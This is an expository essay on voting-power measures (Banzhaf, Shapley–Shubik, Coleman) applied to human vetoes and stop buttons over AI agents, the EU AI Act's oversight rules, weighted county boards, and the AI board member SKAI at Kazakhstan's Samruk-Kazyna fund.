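A different account of the Shapley–Shubik index starts from a roll call, in which the players vote aloud in random order. Shapley and Shubik's orderings seem to assume that everybody votes yes, which the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticized in 1957. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, call a player pivotal if the result is open before that player's vote and certain after it, whether the vote is yes or no. When all three players vote no,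 as in the last column of the table of orderings, H is pivotal in four orderings and each agent in one, the same as when they all vote yes.

If some players vote yes and others no, a single pattern of votes can give quite different numbers. The average over all patterns with the same number of yes votes is again the Shapley–Shubik index. With two yes votes, for example, the probabilities of being pivotal are:

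| Yes votes | H | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H, A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| H, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Votes are *exchangeable* if the probability of a pattern depends only on how many players vote yes, not on which ones. Kurz and Napel prove that a player's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley–Shubik index in every game if and only if the votes are exchangeable. Exchangeability is sufficient by Lloyd Shapley's theorem, because it makes the roll-call score treat interchangeable players alike, and the score already has the other properties that single out his formula. To prove that exchangeability is necessary, Kurz and Napel take any two players i and j and any set X of others, and construct a game in which i and j are interchangeable. The two players have equal scores in this game only if "X and i vote yes" is as likely as "X and j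 vote yes". Replacing one member at a time can turn any coalition into any other of the same size, so all coalitions of the same size must be equally likely.

Fair coin tosses are exchangeable, so the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index can start from the same assumption about how people vote and still give different values, because they count different things as making a difference. Suppose H, A and B vote yes in that order. A is pivotal because A's vote makes the payment certain, but A's vote wasn't needed, since B also votes yes. The Banzhaf measure depends on whether a player could still change the result with everyone else's vote in place. *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) explains the Shapley–Shubik index using a roll call, in which a player gets credit for ending the uncertainty about the result.

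The roll call connects the Shapley–Shubik index to enforcement. The pivotal player completes either a winning coalition of yes votes or a blocking coalition of no votes, after which the remaining voters cannot change the result.

### The axioms

Another way to choose an index is to list the properties a good one should have and find out which formula has them all. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index have three properties in common:

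- *Null player*: a null player scores zero.
- *Symmetry*: players whose roles are interchangeable score the same.
- *Transfer*: for any two rules v and w with the same players, each player's scores under "v or w" and "v and w" add up to that player's scores under v and w.

A coalition wins under "v or w" if it wins under at least one of the two rules, and under "v and w" if it wins under both.

Two further conditions separate the indices. *Efficiency* requires the players' scores to add up to 1, while the *total-power* condition requires a sum equal to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1). Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the three common axioms and efficiency. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) gives the axioms for the Banzhaf measure, with total power in place of efficiency.

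The payment system shows how the proofs work. Its rule is "H and A must approve, or H and B must approve". Joining the two halves with "and" instead of "or" gives the rule that all three must approve. Each of these three rules requires the approval of everyone in some set, so symmetry makes the members' scores equal and the null player axiom makes everyone else's score zero. For a set of t players, efficiency then fixes each member's score at 1/t, while total power fixes it at 1/2^(t−1).

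| Rule | Shapley–Shubik (H, A, B) | Banzhaf measure (H, A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H and A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| H and B | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| H, A and B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| H and at least one of A and B | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

The transfer axiom makes the last row equal to the sum of the first two minus the third. Every simple game is a combination of such "everyone in this set" rules, one for each winning coalition that needs all its members, so the same method determines every player's score in every simple game. The Banzhaf share violates the transfer axiom. H's Banzhaf shares in the first three rows are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, so the axiom would give H 2/3 in the payment system, but H's share there is 3/5.

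These proofs rely mainly on transfer, which is the hardest axiom to defend. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, call it unmotivated, and they consider efficiency and total power either unnecessary or ad hoc. They conclude that nobody has yet found a set of independently justified axioms that singles out one measure. Felsenthal and Machover likewise call Dubey's axiom "by no means compelling". They add that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that any other scheme for assigning power leads to a contradiction. The proof behind that claim relied on adding games together, but the sum of two simple games is usually not a simple game, because a coalition that wins in both would have a value of 2.

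Abe (2026) gives a plainer statement of transfer in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*. If a change of rule adds certain winning coalitions, its effect on each player's score must not depend on what the rule was before. Suppose the company changes its rule so that H and A can release a payment without B. If all three previously had to approve, this raises H's Banzhaf measure from 1/4 to 1/2. If H and B could already release a payment together, it raises the measure from 1/2 to 3/4. The gain is 1/4 in both cases. This is natural for a measure that counts swings, since the same swings appear and disappear each time. But one could reasonably think that a second possible partner is worth less to H than the first, and the axiom rules that out without justification.

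Later work relies less on the transfer axiom but still uses it. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) restates the axiom, offers a weaker alternative, and characterizes the two indices with sets of axioms that differ in only one axiom. Abe shows that characterizing the Shapley–Shubik index requires transfer only for rules without a veto player, provided that a player's score is the same whether one counts winning or blocking coalitions.

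The objection to transfer matters less for an index that has other support. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf measure doesn't need axioms, because the probability of casting a deciding vote justifies it directly. They think the Shapley–Shubik index has only its axioms to support it, and they note that Shapley and Shubik themselves called the orderings "just a convenient conceptual device". If so, the objection damages the Shapley–Shubik index much more. But the roll call also justifies that index directly in terms of probability, under conditions that Kurz and Napel have established.

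### Influence or a share of a prize

The axioms don't determine whether the indices measure influence or an expected share of a prize. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover describe how much these two meanings of power differ.

The influence reading fits a body whose members care about what it decides. They vote on the merits of each proposal and don't need to bargain, so a secret ballot works just as well as an open one. The prize reading fits a body whose members want to be on the winning side for what the winners get. They negotiate a binding agreement before the vote, which is impossible with a secret ballot because nobody can check who kept the agreement. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, adds that there is no convincing general theory of how more than two players would divide the prize, so the Shapley–Shubik index is an uncertain forecast even under the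 prize reading.

Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, reject the classification, arguing that a formula's history does not determine what it measures. One can define the Shapley–Shubik index as the probability of being pivotal, without any prize or bargaining, and one could use the Banzhaf shares to divide a prize.

Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's shared p makes the Shapley–Shubik index a measure of influence, but object that the index is then no longer *a priori*, since it assumes that voters behave like clones. The shared p does assume this, but the roll call gives the same index when the votes are independent coin tosses. Machover finds the roll call unconvincing as a model of sharing a prize, but it could still be a good model of influence. Turnovec and colleagues have the better argument here, and the choice between the indices has to depend on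 the decision in question.

The payment system has no prize to divide, so Coleman's objection to the prize reading applies. H wants to know how often a personal yes or no would change what happens, and the Banzhaf measure gives that frequency under a stated assumption. It may also match practice better in at least one setting. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by the economist Dennis Leech of companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. In that study, the large shareholders' Banzhaf shares were closer to expert judgments of their power than their Shapley–Shubik indices were.

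The case for the Shapley–Shubik index is stronger when members can negotiate the content of a decision. Napel describes a proposal whose most enthusiastic backers join first. The pivotal member is the least enthusiastic one whose support is still required, and can demand changes in return. He also considers a committee that chooses a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget, by simple majority. If each member has a favourite point and prefers options closer to it, the favourite of the middle member, counted by votes, is the only option that no other proposal can defeat. If the favourites are independent draws from the same distribution, every ordering of the members along the scale is equally likely, and a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that the committee chooses exactly what that member wants. People and AI systems who negotiate over how much to spend, rather than vote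 on a finished proposal, are closer to this case.

Abizadeh and Vetta object to both indices because a player can help to bring about a result without casting a deciding vote. When all three members of a committee that decides by majority vote yes, no single member could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to say that none of them contributed. Their *recursive measure* gives partial credit. They switch one member at a time from yes to no, which produces three different two-to-one votes. Each member casts a deciding yes vote in two of the three, and so gets a credit of 2/3 for the unanimous vote. This may well be a better account of who is responsible for a decision, but it gives too much credit when the question is about enforcement, because a member whose vote was not needed could not have enforced a different result.

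Neither the Banzhaf nor the Shapley–Shubik index distinguishes the power to make things happen from the power to stop them. Every simple game has a *dual* game, whose winning coalitions are the blocking coalitions of the original. In the dual of the payment system, H alone or A and B together could release a payment, but H would need an agent's help to stop one. H's position is very different, yet the swings are still 3, 1 and 1, and the Shapley–Shubik indices are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Coleman's two powers swap values: H's power to prevent falls from 1 to 3/5, and H's power to initiate rises from 3/5 to 1. The two Coleman powers are therefore the most informative scores for what a person can enforce, and the Banzhaf measure is a reasonable single-number summary of them.

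### Comparing one structure with another

A company deciding how much authority to give its AI agents will want to compare rules as well as the players under one rule. Here are H's scores under three possible rules for the payment system.

| Rule | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H and at least one agent | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/5 |
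| Any two of the three | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 |

The Banzhaf measure is comparable across the rows because it is always the probability that H casts the deciding vote, under the same assumption about the other votes. The Banzhaf share divides H's swings by all players' swings, and that total also changes with the rule. H's vote decides the result twice as often when any two players can approve as when all three must, but the same is true of the agents' votes, so H's share stays at 1/3. The Shapley–Shubik index always adds up to 1 across the players and doesn't show the difference either. The difference is wider in larger groups. Machover compares two bodies with seven equal voters and finds that each voter's Banzhaf measure is 5/16 under majority rule and 1/64 under unanimity, although each has a seventh of the total in both.

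A player's Banzhaf share can rise while its influence falls. Turnovec and colleagues take a committee of five with the rule [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1] and have the largest member permanently give up one of its six votes. Its swings drop from nine to eight out of 16, but its share rises from 9/19 to 1/2 because the three smallest members lose all their swings. The shares alone would suggest that the member gained power by giving up a vote, whereas its Shapley–Shubik index falls from 0.55 to 0.5. Felsenthal and Machover find the same effect on shares in the Council. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's share rose but its Banzhaf measure fell, as did that of every other existing member.

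Turnovec and colleagues doubt that a committee's total power can vary. A committee has the authority to decide whatever its voting rule, and that authority seems to stay the same when the quota changes. The sum of the Banzhaf measures does vary. It is 5/4 for the payment system and 3/2 for a rule that lets any two of the three players approve a decision. But this sum is the average number of players who could change the result alone, and some votes have two such players or none. It can therefore change while the committee's authority stays the same. The comparison between rules concerns H's own chance of casting the deciding vote, so the committee's total power is irrelevant to it.

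A player should not always want a higher Banzhaf measure. Machover remarks that a voter who expects to agree with the others as often as not will prefer majority rule, while a voter who fears the others and expects to oppose them will prefer unanimity. In the payment system, a person who distrusted both agents might well prefer requiring all three to approve, which gives the person a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, to requiring any two, which gives 1/2. On Coleman's measures, that choice would raise the person's power to prevent action from 1/2 to 1 and lower their power to initiate it from 1/2 to 1/7.

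## Scoring a human veto or stop button

The safeguard people most often ask for when AI systems act on their own is a person who can refuse an action or halt the machine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight as amended to 27 July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", where appropriate and proportionate. It does not specify how many of them must agree to a stop. A company with two overseers could give each of them a button that works alone, or it could install one switch that needs both their keys. Each overseer's Banzhaf measure and Shapley–Shubik index are 1/2 in both cases, even though the safeguards are very different.

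### One button each, or two keys

A coalition wins if it can force a stop. If two people each have a stop button, every coalition except the empty one wins, but if stopping requires both of their keys, only the two people together win.

| | A button each | Two keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning coalitions | 3 | 1 |
| Losing coalitions | 1 | 3 |
| Swings per person | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
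| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power to initiate a stop | 1 | 1/3 |
| Power to prevent a stop | 1/3 | 1 |

The two arrangements are duals of each other, and every game has the same Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik scores as its dual. To see why, write v(S) = 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses, and let N∖S be all the players outside S. The dual game is

v*(S) = 1 − v(N∖S).

Suppose player i has a swing in the dual when joining S, so v*(S) = 0 and v*(S ∪ {i}) = 1. In the original game, this means that the players outside S win together but lose without i. So i also has a swing in the original game when joining the other players outside S. Each swing in one game matches exactly one swing in the other, so i's Banzhaf measure is the same in both games.

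The matching coalition has n − |S| − 1 members. The Shapley–Shubik weight, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, stays the same when |S| and n − |S| − 1 are swapped, so the Shapley–Shubik indices are equal too. But a coalition wins in the dual exactly when the players outside it lose in the original, so the numbers of winning and losing coalitions swap, and so do Coleman's two powers.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, describe the same symmetry from the voter's side. If a person's yes decides a vote, that person's no would also have decided it, with everyone else's vote unchanged. Both indices count only deciding votes, so each player's yes-power and no-power are equal under every rule. Abizadeh and Vetta's own recursive measure also gives partial credit to votes that weren't needed, and it can give yes-power and no-power different values. With a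 button each, a person scores 3/8 for yes votes and 1/4 for no votes, where yes means "stop". With two keys, the scores are reversed. The total is 5/8 in both cases, so even this measure distinguishes the arrangements only if one reports the yes and no scores separately.

The difference matters most when one of the two people is asleep, locked out or deceived. With a button each, the other person can still stop the system. With two keys, nobody can. (Two keys protect better against a person who stops the system by mistake or out of malice, which may be the greater worry in a power station.)

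Adding more people makes the scores even more misleading. If five people each have a button, each person's Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to 1/16, because a press changes the result only if none of the other four people press. Yet each person can still stop the system alone, and the system is harder to keep running against people's wishes. The measure would also be 1/16 if all five people had to turn a key to stop the system. The power to initiate a stop differs between the two cases, at 1 with five buttons and 1/31 with five keys.

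### A veto with a minority share

Suppose an action needs the approval of one person, H, and at least two of three AI agents. Four of the 16 possible coalitions win, and all four include H. H has four swings, one for joining each of the three pairs of agents and one for joining all three agents together. Each agent has two swings, one for each of the other agents it can join alongside H.

| Score | H | Each agent |
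| --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf share | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/2 |
| Power to initiate | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The person can block any action, but a company that reported only Banzhaf shares would show the agents holding 60 percent of the power and the person 40 percent.

Under the rule that H and a majority of the agents must approve, H's share can become very small as the number of agents grows.

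| Number of agents | H's Banzhaf share | H's Banzhaf measure | H's Shapley–Shubik index | H's power to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 35% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 27% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 11% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Adding agents doesn't change how often H is decisive, as long as their number stays odd. A majority of an odd number of agents votes yes half the time, so H's vote decides the outcome half the time. In a random ordering, H is equally likely to come in any position, and in half of those positions a majority of the agents has already joined. Only H's share of all swings falls, because more agents add more swings to the total.

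The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. If an AI agent has a veto over a 101-person board that decides by majority, the agent's Banzhaf share is 11 percent. A rule that capped every AI system's share at 15 percent would therefore allow an AI system to block every board decision.

A veto player's Shapley–Shubik index is never below 1/|S|, where S is any winning coalition, so a veto in a body where three players can form a winning coalition is worth at least 1/3. Felsenthal and Machover once proposed this floor as a test for shares of power and found that the Banzhaf share can fail it. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that the floor concerns the price of a vote. An outsider who wants the action to go ahead, and knows nothing about how anyone will vote, would do best to bribe the smallest winning coalition. A veto player is in every winning coalition, so the outsider should be willing to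 pay that player at least an equal part of the total.

The Banzhaf measure is still suitable when an attacker can compromise only one player. An attacker who intends to capture enough players to force the result is closer to the case Abizadeh and Vetta describe.

### Two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a voting rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance, for example by comparing faces with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can cause someone to lose their liberty, so the exception could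 remove the safeguard where it is most needed.

Nobody has to follow the two-person rule yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, signed on 8 July 2026, did not change the rule's wording but applies it to these systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

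We can treat the system and the two people as three players who must all approve, as in the strictest version of the payment rule. Reporting a match counts as the system's approval, since without a match there is no identification to act on. An organization could also require more than the legal minimum of two people to confirm. The table gives each player's scores for one to five confirmers.

| People who must all confirm | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf share and Shapley–Shubik index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
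| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/15 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/31 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/63 |

Under any voting rule, adding a confirmer, a player whose approval is always required, halves each existing player's Banzhaf measure. The new winning coalitions are the old ones with the confirmer added, so their number stays the same, as does each existing player's number of swings. But the number of vote combinations doubles, which halves the Banzhaf measure. The power to prevent is a player's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, so it doesn't change.

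Abizadeh and Vetta consider this a defect of the Banzhaf measure. They argue that if every member of a winning coalition has a veto, each should score at least an equal share of a dictator's score, because the members can dictate the result together and each can also block it alone. A dictator's Banzhaf measure is 1, so each of the three players in the two-person rule should score at least 1/3, but each scores only 1/4. The Shapley–Shubik index meets this requirement.

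Their objection is right if the score is supposed to describe the safeguard. But 1/4 correctly measures how often one player's vote decides the result when the others vote by coin toss. In three cases out of four, at least one of the others refuses, so another refusal changes nothing. The measure falls as confirmers are added because each veto serves as a backup for the others, and an organization would presumably add confirmers to get that backup.

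The Shapley–Shubik index has its own problem with added vetoes. Suppose the payment system, which requires approval from H and at least one of agents A and B, also requires approval from a second person, K.

| | Before: H | Before: A | After: H | After: A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf measure | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

H's Banzhaf measure is three times A's both before and after the new veto is added, but H's Shapley–Shubik index rises from four times A's to five times A's. Felsenthal and Machover see no reason why a new veto should help one existing player more than another, and this is part of why they reject the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. Abizadeh and Vetta think this requirement is too strict for measures that give partial credit, since a new veto over yes may matter more to a player whose influence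 lies mostly in voting yes. They therefore compare one player's yes-power only with another's yes-power, but the Shapley–Shubik index fails this looser test too.

Whether each confirmer has a veto depends on how an organization applies the rule. Article 14(5) requires two confirmations but doesn't bar the user from asking a third person after one has refused. *Recital 73* in the law's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows the confirmers to come from one or more organizations and to include the person operating the system. Under the recital, it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks automatically.

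If three people are qualified to confirm and any two will do, the rule is the same as for H and the three agents, with the roles reversed. The AI system now has the veto, and each person's power to prevent action is 1/2. In a pool of five, it is 2/13, or about 15 percent. In a pool of ten, it is below 1 percent, because nine of the ten people would have to refuse to block the action. An organization that wants each refusal to count should name the two confirmers before they see the match and treat one refusal as final. Each confirmer's power to prevent action is then 1, even if that person approves every match without checking.

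### How a town got a veto by accident

The vetoes in these examples were deliberate, but a veto can also arise unintentionally when somebody chooses voting weights to produce particular Banzhaf shares. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, reports such a case in Ontario County, New York. The county's 21-member Board of Supervisors uses weighted voting because its members represent towns and city wards of different sizes. The New York Court of Appeals ruled in 1967 that in such bodies a representative's voting power, rather than voting weight, must roughly correspond to population, and it required computer analyses to demonstrate this. Ontario County commissioned one of the paper's authors to find suitable weights for simple majorities and for three larger thresholds.

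At a threshold of three quarters, the best weights the search found gave the town of Victor 26.5 percent of the vote, although it has 14.1 percent of the population and the next largest town has 12.6 percent. A member with more than 25 percent of the weight can block any measure that needs three quarters, so Victor had a veto. The weights were nearly perfect on the court's test, because each member's Banzhaf share closely matched its share of the population.

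This happens because a large member's Banzhaf share falls further below its weight as the threshold rises towards unanimity. If the board required unanimity, all 21 members would have a share of 1/21, or just under 5 percent, whatever their weights. To bring Victor's share up to 14.1 percent, the search had to keep adding weight until the town had a veto.

Cases like Victor's are fairly common. De Raaij and colleagues calculated weights for all 16 New York counties that vote this way, again with a threshold of three quarters. In seven of them, the largest town received a veto that its population didn't justify.

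The International Monetary Fund has a similar gap between shares and vetoes. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) explains that the Fund's Board of Governors requires 85 percent of the vote for some important decisions. Dennis Leech calculated in 2002 that at this threshold the United States had 17.5 percent of the weight among the Fund's executive directors, enough for a veto, but a Banzhaf share of only 6.5 percent. It would have needed 67.5 percent of the weight to have a Banzhaf share of 17.5 percent. Petróczy keeps the weights of the Board of Governors fixed, changes the threshold, and finds that Banzhaf shares match weights best at 58 or 59 percent. But a member with 17.5 percent of the vote has no veto at that threshold, so matching shares to weights more closely could remove the veto as a safeguard.

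### The adaptive Banzhaf index

De Raaij and colleagues blame the coin tosses. If many members vote yes with probability one half, the yes votes nearly always carry about half the weight, and a measure that needs three quarters almost never comes close to passing. The ordinary index therefore rests on very rare events. Their *adaptive Banzhaf index* assumes instead that each player votes yes with a probability equal to the quota q, written as a fraction of the total weight. A swing on joining coalition S then counts for

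q^|S| × (1 − q)^(n − |S| − 1),

and dividing each player's total by the sum for all players gives shares.

Their worked example has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a coalition needs more than 0.6 to win. This is the payment system again, with H as the heaviest player. Agent A has a swing when H votes yes and B votes no, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. H has a swing unless both agents vote no, which has probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. H's share is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.24 + 0.24) = 7/11, compared with 3/5 under the ordinary index.

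Under the main theorem, as a body grows without limit and every member's weight stays below a fixed bound, the ratio of any two members' adaptive scores approaches the ratio of their weights. The theorem requires a technical condition that excludes cases such as one member with weight 1 among members who all have weight 2. When the probability of a yes equals the quota, the total weight of the yes votes is about equally likely to take any value close to the quota, so a member with twice the weight of another is about twice as likely to cast the deciding vote. Among indices that assume independent votes and treat all players alike, only the adaptive index has this property at every quota. The paper also derives the limiting ratio for the ordinary Banzhaf index, which had been an open problem since 2004.

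With weights chosen by the adaptive index, Victor's vote stays close to its share of the population, and the town gets a veto only when the threshold reaches about 86 percent, high enough for its population to justify one. In Hamilton County, however, the adaptive weights leave the largest town just short of a veto at a three-quarters threshold, even though it has just enough people to deserve one.

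Under the new index, the best possible weights can still give a veto to a member with an arbitrarily small target share. De Raaij and colleagues prove that this can happen for every quota between one half and one and every probability of voting yes. They believe such cases are rare when the probability equals the quota, because their constructions depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Experiments support this, but it remains a conjecture.

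The adaptive index also depends on how the rule is written. If the quota in the worked example were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same coalitions would win, but H's share would rise from 64 to 68 percent. With other weights that produce the same winning coalitions, H's share can be anything from 60 to nearly 100 percent. The paper argues that this doesn't matter for its purpose, since the law fixes the quota in advance and the effect vanishes in large bodies. But it matters a great deal for a small group of people and AI systems. "H and at least one agent must approve" is a complete rule with no quota, so its adaptive score is undefined until someone chooses one.

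For the two-person rule on biometric matches, the adaptive index leaves the shares at 1/3 each, by symmetry. It also gives each of two people a share of 1/2 whether either can press a stop button alone or both must turn their keys together. The index corrects the relation between weights and power in large bodies that require more than a simple majority, but a veto or a stop button needs a different measure.

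### Which number to report

Coleman's power to prevent action and power to initiate action are better suited to scoring a veto or stop button, as long as one specifies the outcome before calculating them. People in Ontario County would have seen the problem immediately from the power to prevent, because Victor's was 1, which means it could block any proposal.

| What a person should be able to do | Outcome to force | Measure to report | Meaning of a score of 1 |
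| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse approval | The action | Power to prevent | No coalition can force the action without this person |
| Stop a system | The stop | Power to initiate | This person can force the stop alone |
| Start an action | The action | Power to initiate | This person can force the action alone |

A score of 1 in this table doesn't depend on the assumption that players vote at random. The power to prevent is 1 only if the player belongs to every winning coalition and has a swing in each. The power to initiate is 1 only if the player can turn every losing coalition into a winning one, including the empty coalition. Any score below 1 is a frequency under random voting, and a person who relies on it is making an assumption about how the other players will behave.

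The score for a stop button should measure the person's power to force a stop, because a veto over "continue" may not be enough. In the earlier machine with the matching buttons, the person can veto "continue", so their power to prevent is 1, but their power to initiate a stop is only 1/3.

A person may need more than one of these scores. When two fixed people must confirm a biometric match, each has a power of 1 to prevent action and a power of 1/7 to initiate it. That is reasonable for someone whose job is to catch errors, but it would suit an emergency coordinator badly, who may need to order an evacuation while the others hesitate.

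## Scoring people as a group: a board with AI members

One person's score doesn't measure how much control people have as a group. Two people who each have a stop button, for example, are safer together than you would expect from either person's score. A board where an AI system already holds a vote is a good test case for group scores. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns many of the country's largest companies in oil, gas, uranium, railways and telecommunications. In September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the fund's board of directors.

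### SKAI's seat

*First in the Region* (2025), an announcement by the fund Samruk-Kazyna, describes SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. It analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI's vote extends to strategic and financial decisions.

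The board had six human members when SKAI joined. A seventh joined in December 2025 and left in March 2026, and a replacement took the seat in April. The dates come from the Samruk-Kazyna fund's sustainability report, *Board of Directors*.

| Period | People | Members including SKAI | Majority if all attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 September to 19 December 2025 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 December 2025 to 25 March 2026 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
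| 26 March to 23 April 2026 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| From 24 April 2026 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Official documents differ on what kind of member SKAI is. The announcement called it independent, but the sustainability report lists it among eight members and counts only four independent directors, all human. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft document for listing the state railway company in Hong Kong, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis". When the seventh human member joined in December, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025), a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange, said the board consisted of "eight people".

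SKAI still had its vote in September 2026, according to *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Its future is less certain now. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, who also sat on the board, on 11 November on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. A new chief executive took over on 1 December, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for proposals to reform the fund within a month. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that Tokayev's complaints about the fund included ineffective boards of directors.

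SKAI's votes are not public. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, but not how it voted. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), mentions only that SKAI reported on the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers, which had risen 75 percent in a year to 721 billion tenge. SKAI would not have needed a vote to do this. The company law requires the minutes of meetings held in person to show how each member voted, so the fund should have a record of SKAI's votes at those meetings.

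### Whether the vote is valid

Kazakhstan's company law, *On joint stock companies*, allows only individuals to be board members and forbids them to transfer their functions to anybody else. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis, Ospanov (2025) concludes that current legislation doesn't provide for an AI director. Samruk-Kazyna, the fund in question, replied to an association of minority shareholders by citing the special law that governs it, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov objects that this rule settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The company law also applies unless the special law provides otherwise, and the special law has no different rule on eligibility. I find Ospanov's reading more convincing, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

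Absentee voting makes the problem worse. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Somebody has to upload SKAI's materials and sign its ballot, and Ospanov points out that a court might regard this as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards a quorum.

If a board breaks the rules of procedure, a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can challenge it in court, and so can a shareholder whose rights the decision violates. The sole shareholder elected SKAI, so a challenge seems more likely to come from a dissenting director. Ospanov advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

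### What happens on a tie

Under the company law, each director has one vote and the board decides by a simple majority of the members attending, so a proposal fails on a four–four tie. But the law lets a company's charter give the chair a casting vote. The fund describes its own rule only as a simple majority, and the Government of Kazakhstan's 2021 amendments to the fund's charter, *Изменения и дополнения в Устав АО «Самрук-Қазына»*, don't mention ties. Ties therefore fail by default, but a casting vote would change the scores enough to justify computing both versions.

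The 2021 changes provided for a board of seven: two state officials, four independent directors and the chief executive. Ties were less of a concern on that board because seven members can't tie if all of them vote. SKAI's extra seat made a tie possible at full attendance.

On a board of eight where ties fail, a member's vote decides the result if exactly four of the other seven vote yes. This happens in 35 of the 128 combinations of the other members' votes, so each member's Banzhaf measure is 35/128. On a board of seven, exactly three of the other six have to vote yes, which happens in 20 of 64 combinations.

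A casting vote gives the chair more swings. Because the chair's side wins all ties, the chair's vote decides the result when three or four of the other seven members vote yes, which happens in 35 + 35 = 70 combinations. Any other member has a swing in two situations. If the chair and two of the remaining six vote yes, one more yes produces a tie that the chair wins. If the chair votes no and four of the six vote yes, one more yes gives a majority of five. Each situation can happen in 15 ways.

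| Board and rule | Chair | Each other person | SKAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six people and SKAI, 4 votes needed | 20/64 (31%) | 20/64 (31%) | 20/64 (31%) |
| Seven people and SKAI, ties fail | 35/128 (27%) | 35/128 (27%) | 35/128 (27%) |
| Seven people and SKAI, chair breaks ties | 70/128 (55%) | 30/128 (23%) | 30/128 (23%) |

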